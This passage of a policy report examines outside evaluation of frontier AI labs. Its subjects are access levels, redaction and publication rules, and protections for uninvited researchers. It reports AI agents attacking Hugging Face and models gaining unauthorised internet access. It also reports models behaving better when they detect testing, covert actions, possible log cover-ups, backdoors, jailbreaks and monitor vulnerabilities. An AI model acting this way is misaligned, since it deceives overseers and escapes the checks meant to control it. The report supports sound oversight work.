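OpenAI provided the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. The team could not run the main model, and the terms excluded the work on training. Six of the seven agreed questions closely matched ones in METR's proposal, but they were mostly about what had happened and how the agents reasoned at the time. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry did well by that lower standard, but it came with no commitment to a fuller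 investigation afterwards.

The inquiry's terms ruled out asking whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, but METR could still speak about the wider problem elsewhere. On 30 September, its president testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers patterns across the industry as well as the Hugging Face attack.

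### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic had four agent incidents of its own, in which its models gained unauthorised access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them by mistake, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company disclosed three incidents on 30 July and discovered the fourth, which dated from January, only in August. Outsiders invited by a lab to study a known incident would probably not have found the fourth, and a law that requires labs to report incidents helps only with those they have noticed.

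In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the access as a way to be accountable for safety decisions that depend on information the company cannot publish. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

The redaction terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident inquiry, show how much a lab can still keep from the public. Anthropic, like OpenAI, could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

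Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The OpenAI report gave narrower answers but let readers inspect much more of the evidence for them. Better access for evaluators may lead to heavier redaction, since they will see more that a lab wants to keep secret.

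### Which rights would have helped?

Most of the limits on the OpenAI inquiry came from its terms, so enforceable rights could have removed them. The volume of evidence would still have been a problem, but the team could have checked more of it with more time and a free choice of analysis tools.

| Limit at OpenAI | Effect on the inquiry | Right that would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI set the dates and agreed to only seven questions | No investigation of training, safeguards or events after 13 July | Access, with the evaluator or a regulator setting the scope |
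| The team could not run HPIM | No experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents | Access to every model involved, with a duty on the lab to keep a working copy |
| OpenAI selected the early transcripts | The first 285 or so held about 30% of the activity | Disclosure of complete records and of how the lab gathered them |
| OpenAI planned for two days and extended the inquiry by invitation | The team lacked time to absorb some of its own analysis | Access for as long as the questions reasonably require |
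| The team relied on Sol, which had taken part in the attack | Errors or deception in the analysis could have gone unnoticed | Access that includes independent computing power and a free choice of analysis tools |
| OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Only thirty raw excerpts, and gaps on how OpenAI trained HPIM | Publication, with redaction only on listed grounds |
| The team worried about discouraging future invitations | The worry affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction | Access that needs no invitation, backed by protection from retaliation |

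## How much access does a sound evaluation need?

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what it is trying to find out. An evaluator can learn a lot about whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent by asking it in many different ways. Asking works less well for finding out whether a model behaves safely only because it has detected the test. To find out whether the lab's staff read the alerts from their monitoring system, an evaluator needs documents and interviews. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack couldn't run the main model, so it could describe the agents' behaviour better than it could explain it.

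### What each kind of access reveals

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights, the numbers that the lab set during training, to calculate new numbers called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one and repeats the process. An evaluator with black-box access sees only the model's input and output text. An evaluator with white-box access also sees the weights and activations. Grey-box access falls between the two.

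Rare behaviour is hard to find from outputs alone. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. If the lab reveals the probability of each token in that answer, the evaluator can multiply those probabilities to get the probability of the whole answer without waiting for it to appear. The evaluator still has to know which wording to look for, and the model might express the same dangerous content in many other ways.

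Some kinds of black-box access are much better than others. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category the raw chain of thought and "helpful-only" versions of a model, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. Both help an evaluator distinguish a model that can't do something from one that refuses to. An evaluator who tests only the public product may see a refusal and learn nothing about what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards.

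An evaluator can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data, to bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. This is particularly useful if customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves. The evaluator can also use activations, the model's internal activity, to train a probe, a small program that predicts, for example, whether the model is lying. Gradients show how a small internal change would alter the output, so the evaluator can use them to search for weaknesses systematically.

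Information about the model helps an evaluator decide what to test and how to interpret the results. The mix of training data suggests which dangerous subjects the model may have learned. The system prompt, which contains the lab's standing instructions to the model, may explain why the model refused a question it seemed unable to answer. The lab's internal test results, if detailed enough, let the evaluator check the lab's claims. For one evaluation, METR received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

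To investigate a company's conduct, evaluators need access to documents and staff more than to the model's activations. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits the findings of its four-company exercise to both non-public information and access to internal models.

An evaluator also needs time to use this access. Charnock and colleagues think that an evaluator with three weeks or less can usually use existing tests to find only obvious problems, because it cannot design new tests or repeat those that fail. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer evaluation takes up lab staff's time and may delay the release. The lab may also keep changing the model, leaving the evaluator with results for a version nobody will use.

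### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels, which they relate to different readings of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries to helpful-only versions and versions from earlier in training, raw chain of thought, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics in or left out of the training data, performance of safeguards, the lab's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 working days | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
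| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model selects tokens, responses of the safety filters | How the lab ran its tests, how it connects the model to tools and data | At least 20 working days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, the safety filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

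More access should reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Evaluators miss a danger if they never find a prompt that reveals it, and fine-tuning the model or searching its internals gives them more ways to find the danger. They raise a false alarm if, for example, the model completes a hacking task using a tool that the released product will not have. Knowing how the lab will configure the product prevents that mistake, and extra time lets evaluators repeat a test that gave a surprising result before they report it.

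Charnock and colleagues think labs can clearly provide AL2. Labs had already provided most of its elements to someone, though seldom all together. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model by January 2026. They based their levels on published practice and expert discussion, so the scheme is a sensible vocabulary for describing access, but it does not measure how much better an AL3 evaluation would be.

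The lab would choose the level of access based on its own estimate of what the model can do, as with the Frontier Model Forum's light and deep checks. A law could avoid this by basing the level on facts known before testing, such as how much computing power was used in training, and letting the evaluator ask for more access if early results are worrying.

### Is black-box access enough?

The claim that evaluators need more than black-box access, which lets them query a model and see its outputs, goes back to *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. They argued that evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and that black-box methods had proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They also warned that an evaluator who knows nothing of a model's design may misjudge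 why an input led to an output (recounted in Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). They wanted evaluators to see the model's internals and to know how the lab had built it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. The teams differed in more than one kind of access and presumably in skill, so the comparison cannot show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. Goyal and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which lie detectors with white-box access did only slightly better than those without.

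Their own study, published in November 2026, is the most systematic evidence so far. They asked how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and more computing power, and whether one can replace another. They trained probes to do three audit tasks and varied the three resources together, running each combination 64 times.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the gap itself ranges from 0 to 1. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who wants a better estimate mostly needs more outputs.

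The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they ranked a manipulated response above an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer, nearest the input, another 0.05. A developer can easily swap one answer for another, but the activations of the early layers still contain traces of the input that produced it.

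### When more queries can replace deeper access

The third task used four real language models, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered simple factual questions after instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive. The probe had to detect the lies from the question and reply, without the instruction. It was trained on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts, and its scores use the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before.

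Goyal and colleagues draw level curves, each connecting combinations of resources that give equal results. The table gives points for tracing one curve for each model, using average scores for the largest probe.

| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 1,000 transcripts, token probabilities only | 3,000 transcripts, token probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
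| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.843 | 0.884 |

With 100 transcripts and the activations of one hidden layer close to the output, an auditor of the Mistral model gets a probe score of 0.849. If the lab withdraws the hidden layer and leaves only the replies and token probabilities, the score falls to 0.691. It rises to 0.823 with 560 transcripts and 0.856 with 1,000, so access to the hidden layer improved the score about as much as a tenfold increase in transcripts. If the lab also withdraws the token probabilities, the score reaches only 0.798 even with 3,000 transcripts.

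On Gemma, the auditor needed about thirty times as many transcripts to make up for losing the same hidden layer. On Llama and Qwen, no number of transcripts that the researchers tried was enough. The shortfall was largest on Qwen, where 3,000 transcripts alone scored 0.884, compared with 0.983 for 100 transcripts and a hidden layer. If a lab offers extra queries in place of activations, they may therefore be a fair substitute on one model and a very poor one on another.

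Whether more transcripts can replace access to a hidden layer also depends on the score the audit has to reach. On Mistral, an auditor can reach 0.85 with either more transcripts or a hidden layer. Reaching 0.95 took a hidden layer and about 1,800 transcripts. Without a hidden layer, the score never passed 0.883.

Most of the benefit came from giving the auditor access to one hidden layer, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But a law that required labs to open only one layer might not secure a sound evaluation, because the probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies. On one new kind, in which models gave wrong answers to users who declared harmful intentions, the probes for Llama and Mistral ended up doing no better than guessing.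 More data sometimes made the probes worse, perhaps because they had become too specialised in the lies used to train them.

Evaluators usually do not know what kind of deception to expect, so these lower scores are probably closer to what they would get in practice. The study also provides little evidence about how much computing power an evaluation needs. The researchers measured compute by the size of the probe, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters, and running an AI agent on long tasks for weeks takes far more computing power. They did not test fine-tuning or access to training data, and they do not present their three tasks as representative.

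Charnock and colleagues argue that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes, since some backdoors stay hidden from an evaluator with black-box access no matter how much else it knows. Goyal and colleagues find that resources are sometimes substitutes. Both can be right. More queries help if the outputs contain the answer and the evaluator just needs more of them, as with a fairness gap. They help much less if the evaluator does not know which query would trigger the behaviour, and not at all if a dishonest lab can make the outputs look normal.

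### Models that notice the test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) gave a newer reason to examine a model's internals. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and sometimes behave better as a result. A deceptive model that does this could pass every black-box test and then act differently in use.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to measure how its speculation about being in a test affected its rate of covert actions. When they removed passages containing such speculation, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator who can only read the reasoning could not run this experiment, which requires changing the text and letting the model continue from there.

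Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect awareness of testing either. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in 0.8 per cent. When the company suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get activations, raw chains of thought, fine-tuning access and model versions with fewer safeguards. If a lab can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do so too. Apollo would benefit from this access, but much of its evidence comes from the labs' own experiments, which gives outsiders a good reason to want the same tools.

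The evidence supports some items more than others. The o3 experiment required control over the model's reasoning text, which a lab can provide without revealing any activations. The Mythos result did require activations, but it depends on tools that may misread them. The lie-detection study is also a reason for caution about trusting a probe outside its training conditions. The case for giving outside evaluators the same access as the lab's own testers is easier to accept. If a lab decides that a model is safe partly because it behaved well with its awareness suppressed, an outsider who can't repeat the test can't check the decision.

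### What could leak

Labs have reasonable objections to giving evaluators full access. A stolen copy of the weights would give a competitor or a hostile state the whole model, and no court order could retrieve it. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture.

Hurel and colleagues set out these dangers in an access-risk matrix for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from the labs, and received funding from Google. For each type of access, the matrix rates risks such as model theft and accidental exposure as low, medium or high. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access.

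Permission to change a model's internals ranked as the most dangerous type of access, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Sending queries and seeing evaluation results were among the least dangerous, but every type carried some risk. For example, a competitor can use large numbers of ordinary queries to train an imitation of the model. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after an evaluation made every other risk worse.

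Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Most of their examples do not involve evaluators. In the closest example, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public file-sharing network in 2023 after Meta had distributed them to approved researchers. That leak is a strong argument against sending evaluators the weights, but a weaker one against letting them run tests on the lab's own servers.

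Evaluators do have security failures. In March 2026, an attacker stole a METR access key and used about $600,000 worth of model credits, according to MSSP Alert's *AI safety organization METR reports API key theft and credit misuse*. A flaw in a researcher's publicly accessible personal system had exposed the key. METR also disclosed a separate attack that probed its public infrastructure. The stolen key was for METR's account for public models, so the theft did not leak a lab's unreleased model. Still, a lab could fairly ask what would have happened if the same researcher had held a more sensitive key.

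The matrix concentrates on what people might do with access and leaves out models that misbehave on their own. This is a serious gap because evaluators often ask for models without safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the three incidents the company disclosed in July involved such models, which got online because of a mistake in a third party's test environment. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Evaluators may need secure facilities for running dangerous models as much as for storing confidential information about them.

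### What secure access can and cannot solve

A lab can let evaluators use grey-box and even some white-box tools without handing over the model. The evaluator sends instructions through an interface, the calculation runs on the lab's servers, and only the results come back. For the most sensitive work, evaluators can use a secure room at the lab, on a machine that blocks file exports. Accounts can expire automatically so that access doesn't continue because someone forgot to revoke it, and evaluators can fine-tune an isolated copy of the model so that their changes don't reach the product.

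Tiered access adds another limit. An evaluator checking a fairness claim does not need activations, and one testing for deception does not by default need the full training data. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only what their task requires and that labs design the environment accordingly. This protects the lab, as long as the lab isn't the only judge of what the task requires.

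Evaluators still remember what they learned after they leave a secure room. One who works for several labs might unintentionally carry useful ideas from one to another, and one who finds a way round a safeguard will still know it afterwards. Vetting and confidentiality agreements reduce these risks but don't remove them. More advanced methods, such as secure enclaves, which process data in protected hardware, could let both sides keep their secrets. But Charnock and colleagues think these methods must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

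These arrangements also create a risk for the evaluator. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne argued in 2025 that outside evaluation needs mutual privacy, protecting the evaluator's tests from the lab as well as the lab's model from the evaluator. If every query runs on the lab's servers, the lab may see the questions. It could then train the next model on them, even by accident, and the model would score well without being any safer. Some of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend, such as logging sessions and reviewing patterns of queries, make this easier. A third party could instead hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

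An evaluator working remotely also has to trust that the lab is running the right model. In the manipulation study, a probe given only final predictions could not detect a swapped response. Activations from even a small sample of queries might make a swap harder to hide, although nobody has yet shown this on a frontier model.

### What a legal guarantee should specify

Legislators could set a minimum level of access in statute and have a regulator maintain a schedule listing the access needed to examine each kind of claim. A statute that promised "adequate access" would leave the lab and the evaluator to argue about what "adequate" means in the weeks before a release, and one that listed activations, layers and query limits would soon be out of date.

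AL2 is a reasonable minimum for a major frontier release. It would give evaluators at least 20 working days of access to raw chains of thought, token probabilities, a version of the model without safeguards, and fine-tuning in an isolated copy. Evaluators should also get activations when a lab's safety case depends on the model not deceiving its testers, or when the lab's own staff used activations to reach their conclusion. The lab could offer a substitute, such as more queries, but it would have to show that the substitute works for that model and question. The differences between Mistral and Qwen are too large to assume that it does.

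An evaluator with the right kind of access can still fail for lack of queries or computing power, so the schedule should also set amounts for both and specify who pays. It should require the lab to identify the exact version being tested, report later changes, and allow time to retest if those changes are substantial. It should also limit what the lab may do with the evaluator's questions.

In return, the evaluator would have to meet a security standard before receiving anything sensitive, contain any model it ran without safeguards, and report breaches quickly. It would have no right to take away a copy of the weights, since none of these tests requires one if the lab provides suitable tools on its own servers. A lab that suspected a breach could suspend access at once, but an outside body would have to review the suspension within days, because otherwise labs could easily cite security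 to end evaluations they didn't want.

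## What should evaluators be entitled to learn and to publish?

What a lab must disclose to evaluators and what evaluators may publish should be governed by different rules. The right to learn can be a good deal broader than the right to publish, because a lab can share information in confidence. Showing an incident log to six people who have promised secrecy carries a fairly small risk, whereas publishing it lets every competitor and attacker read it.

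### What an evaluator needs to be told

In June 2025, METR published its views on what companies should share about the risks of frontier models. Its later Frontier Risk Report shows what it asks for in practice. METR sorted the facts it gathered for the report into means (what harm the AI agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

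Suppose a lab claims that the AI agents working inside the company could not get away with serious harm. To judge that claim, an evaluator would need to know about:

- **Earlier test results**, for the lab's most capable internal models as well as its products. The lab should include tests that it abandoned or thought had gone wrong, because otherwise it could report only the ones that made the model look harmless.
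- **Incidents** in which agents acted against instructions, including those that did no damage. They are some of the best evidence about what agents might attempt.
- **Internal use**, meaning how many agents the lab runs, on which tasks and with what permissions. An agent that can change the settings of its own monitor has opportunities that most agents lack.
- **Safeguards**, including what the monitors can see, how quickly someone reads an alert, and which gaps the lab already knows about. When a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, they found several new vulnerabilities, which a written description would probably not have revealed.
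- **The reliability of the records**. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, so an evaluator needs to know which people and which agents can alter the logs.

A lab's public report may leave out a lot of what the private version contains. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this with less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR learned this because it could read the private version.

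An evaluator can't ask for a record it has never heard of. A right to disclosure should therefore start with an inventory of the tests the lab has run, the incidents it has logged and the reports its monitoring teams have written. The evaluator could then choose what to read, and the lab would have to give reasons for each refusal.

### Why the public needs evidence as well as verdicts

Anthropic proposes to show evaluators information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. The evaluators would then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic's stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

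Readers of an evaluation have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they should have to trust it as little as possible. Cotra, who works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and the labs' claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. In Cotra's view, evaluators should instead behave like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

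Cotra gives three reasons. First, labs would learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately for social and legal reasons. Second, scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress than lab employees do, could help set safety standards. Third, readers could tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the labs. The third reason matters most for formal standing, since a law that gave evaluators rights would also need some way to show whether they used those rights well.

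METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic gave readers mostly conclusions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Another competent team might have interpreted that evidence differently, but outside scientists can't check because they can't see it. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. The Hugging Face report, for example, described its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

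### The negotiations of October 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be free to publish their most important findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

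Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays that both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new organisations while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

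OpenAI's reply is consistent with the redaction statement in the Hugging Face report, although it lets OpenAI decide what is confidential. Anthropic's reply is harder to defend. A new evaluator may well misunderstand something, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, without any power to stop publication. New evaluators also have the least reputation and bargaining power to resist pressure over their conclusions. The policy could affect a growing share of Anthropic's outside evaluations, since the company is in early discussions with several more organisations.

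Reuters also saw a contract, and the second-hand accounts of it contradict each other. Stan writes that it lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that certain contracts forbid evaluators from disclosing confidential information unless the company authorises it. Radar Digital's version fits the known terms much better, because OpenAI and Anthropic both kept the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. The contract is therefore poor evidence that the labs had given up control.

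Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October, two days after the Reuters story. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. METR published its heavily redacted assessment within three weeks, and both descriptions proved accurate.

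### What the labs fear

According to Reuters, the labs worry most that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors. The worry is reasonable, because six people who spend months inside a lab may learn which training methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and knowing either could save a rival a lot of money.

Some secrecy also serves the public. A published method for getting round a safeguard will help attackers until the lab fixes the weakness, and perhaps afterwards if other labs share it. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's October assessment was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason suits its business, but anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should also hesitate to publish evidence that could speed it up.

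The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. If a new training method makes a model both more capable and more likely to deceive, an evaluator can hardly explain the deception without mentioning the method. The labs also have a less legitimate reason to want secrecy. Reuters notes that they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, and an unflattering report could cost them money even if it revealed no secrets.

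One measure under discussion would have lab employees observe evaluators at work, to limit leaks before anyone writes a report. This might be sensible while evaluators handle model weights or training code, but it would be a serious problem during interviews, because a lab engineer is unlikely to speak candidly about a neglected safeguard in front of a colleague.

The other measure would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. For individuals, this seems a small restriction to accept in return for better access. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have had staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, and few organisations could take its place. An evaluator that works with several labs can also notice when one of them has unusually weak monitoring.

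METR already separates its staff by project. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy in an outline of its confidentiality practices. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and everyone refers to it by an animal codename, even in conversations where both people know which lab made it. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. A lab could reasonably require similar precautions from any embedded evaluator. These precautions would address most of the lab's fears about rivals without giving it control over the report.

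### One disputed figure under five rules

METR used Anthropic's private August report to check the claim that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The figure became public, but if Anthropic had objected that publishing it would reveal too much to competitors, its release would have depended on the rule for settling disputes.

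Under lab approval, METR would send Anthropic its report and couldn't publish until the company agreed. Suppose Anthropic asked METR to write "less than two", which is true. METR could accept the wording or give up the whole report, including findings that nobody disputes. It would probably accept, and readers would not know the two had disagreed.

Under redaction with a public statement, Anthropic removes the figure, and METR tells readers that one of its findings depended significantly on something redacted. This is much better than approval because readers know that evidence is missing, though not whether it made the situation look better or worse. METR could not explain much further, because a note that the missing number was "much closer to two than the public wording suggests" would practically reveal it. In its October assessment, METR found some redactions hard to describe without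 giving away what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

**A fixed review period.** Anthropic gets the draft for, say, two weeks. It can correct errors, argue for cuts and write a reply, but METR makes the final decision. The figure appears on the fifteenth day, perhaps beside a note from Anthropic that the indicator probably overstates the speed-up. For this finding, that is clearly the best result of the five, because readers get both the number and the company's best argument against it. But it would be a bad rule for a working attack on a safeguard, because nobody could undo the publication if METR misjudged the danger.

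A **neutral arbiter**, controlled by neither side, would read the private report and decide whether Anthropic's objection is good enough. The arbiter might reason that competitors could learn from the 1.97 figure how much faster Anthropic's research has become, but not how to achieve the same, and allow METR to publish the number without the details behind it. The arbiter would need technical knowledge, strict confidentiality and a short deadline. The rule must also specify what happens if the arbiter misses that deadline, because the lab gains from delay if the figure stays secret until the decision, and METR gains if it can publish in the meantime.

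One option is to omit the figure from the public report but give the regulator an unredacted copy, along with both sides' arguments. Anthropic could not then rely on the vaguer public wording when dealing with the regulator. However, customers and outside scientists still would not see the figure, and the regulator might not act on it, so this option works well only as an addition to the other rules.

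A combination of rules would work better than any single one. The lab should have a fixed period to comment and to request redactions on listed grounds, such as security, personal data and technical methods that a competitor could use. It should not be able to redact the evaluator's conclusion or, in most cases, a number that shows only how large a risk is. If the evaluator disputes a redaction, an arbiter should decide within days, and the evaluator should publish the undisputed parts on time. The regulator should always get the unredacted report. Redactions that protect commercial secrets should expire, because a figure that is valuable to competitors now may be worth little within a year.

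Rules about redaction also need to cover evidence that the lab never put in its report. When METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The section still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and summarized the results for readers. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. A lab that faced strict limits on redaction could avoid them by writing shorter reports, so evaluators should be able to say what the lab left out as well as what it redacted.

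### When the finding is that nothing is wrong

Non-disclosure terms can also prevent evaluators from publishing reassuring findings. Suppose a rumour spreads that some lab has an unreleased model that can break into banks by itself. An evaluator that has tested the best internal models at every major lab knows that none is close to being able to do this. It might be unable to say so, because the denial would reveal which models it had tested and how capable they were.

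METR's policy shows how far this caution can go. METR tells staff to base comments about labs only on public information. Outside official communications, they should avoid blanket statements, such as that every lab is still far from being able to do a given task. They are also warned against confirming that METR lacks access to something. If an employee said METR had no access to three labs' models and then declined to comment on a fourth, the listener could guess that METR had access to the fourth. These restrictions apply whether the true answer is alarming or reassuring.

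This is sensible for casual conversation, and METR can still publish reassuring results in its official reports. But those reports may take months and are subject to whatever approval or redaction terms the lab negotiated. A lab has several reasons to block even good news. The result may reveal an unreleased model, or show investors that the model is less capable than they had hoped. A lab that publishes every reassuring result will also look guilty the first time it publishes nothing, so a lab that expects a bad result eventually has a reason to keep all results private.

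The public then can't tell what an evaluator's silence means. People may worry about a danger that someone has already ruled out, and another lab may speed up its work because it wrongly believes a competitor is ahead. Even a published reassurance may not persuade anyone if the lab has redacted the evidence for it.

An evaluator could avoid much of this by committing to a publication date before testing starts. Medical researchers similarly register trials in advance so that disappointing results can't quietly disappear. The evaluator would announce the question, the date and perhaps a codename for the model, and would have to publish at least a short conclusion on that date, whatever it found. The lab could still ask for redactions under the agreed rules, but it could not block publication entirely after seeing the result.

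## What protects researchers whom no lab has invited?

Academics, journalists and civil society groups can test a public AI product without a contract, so the lab doesn't get to redact their drafts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites many faults that outsiders found after release, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and ways to remove those safeguards by fine-tuning without the lab noticing.

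Researchers whom no lab has invited need an account to test a closed AI product, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that the company can restrict the account. To open one, a researcher must accept terms of service, and in 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what a red team does. Researchers can test models with downloadable weights on their own computers without an account, but most people use the closed products.

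### Losing the account

Account suspension is the best-documented threat. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so readers can't check how many cases there were or what led to them.

In the public case, Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen repeatedly and kept the subscription fees, but Southen opened new accounts and finished the project.

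The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives another example. A team studying jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. The team tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Longpre and colleagues also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

The risk of suspension therefore matters most to researchers who need the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose milder attacks to study, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did safety research, so it may understate the problem by leaving out anyone who was deterred entirely.

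### Lawsuits and prosecution

A lab could sue a researcher for breaking its terms of service. Midjourney's terms warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues think companies have used such terms to deter research into copyright. But the cases they describe are account suspensions, and a lab that dislikes a study can close the researcher's account for far less than a lawsuit would cost.

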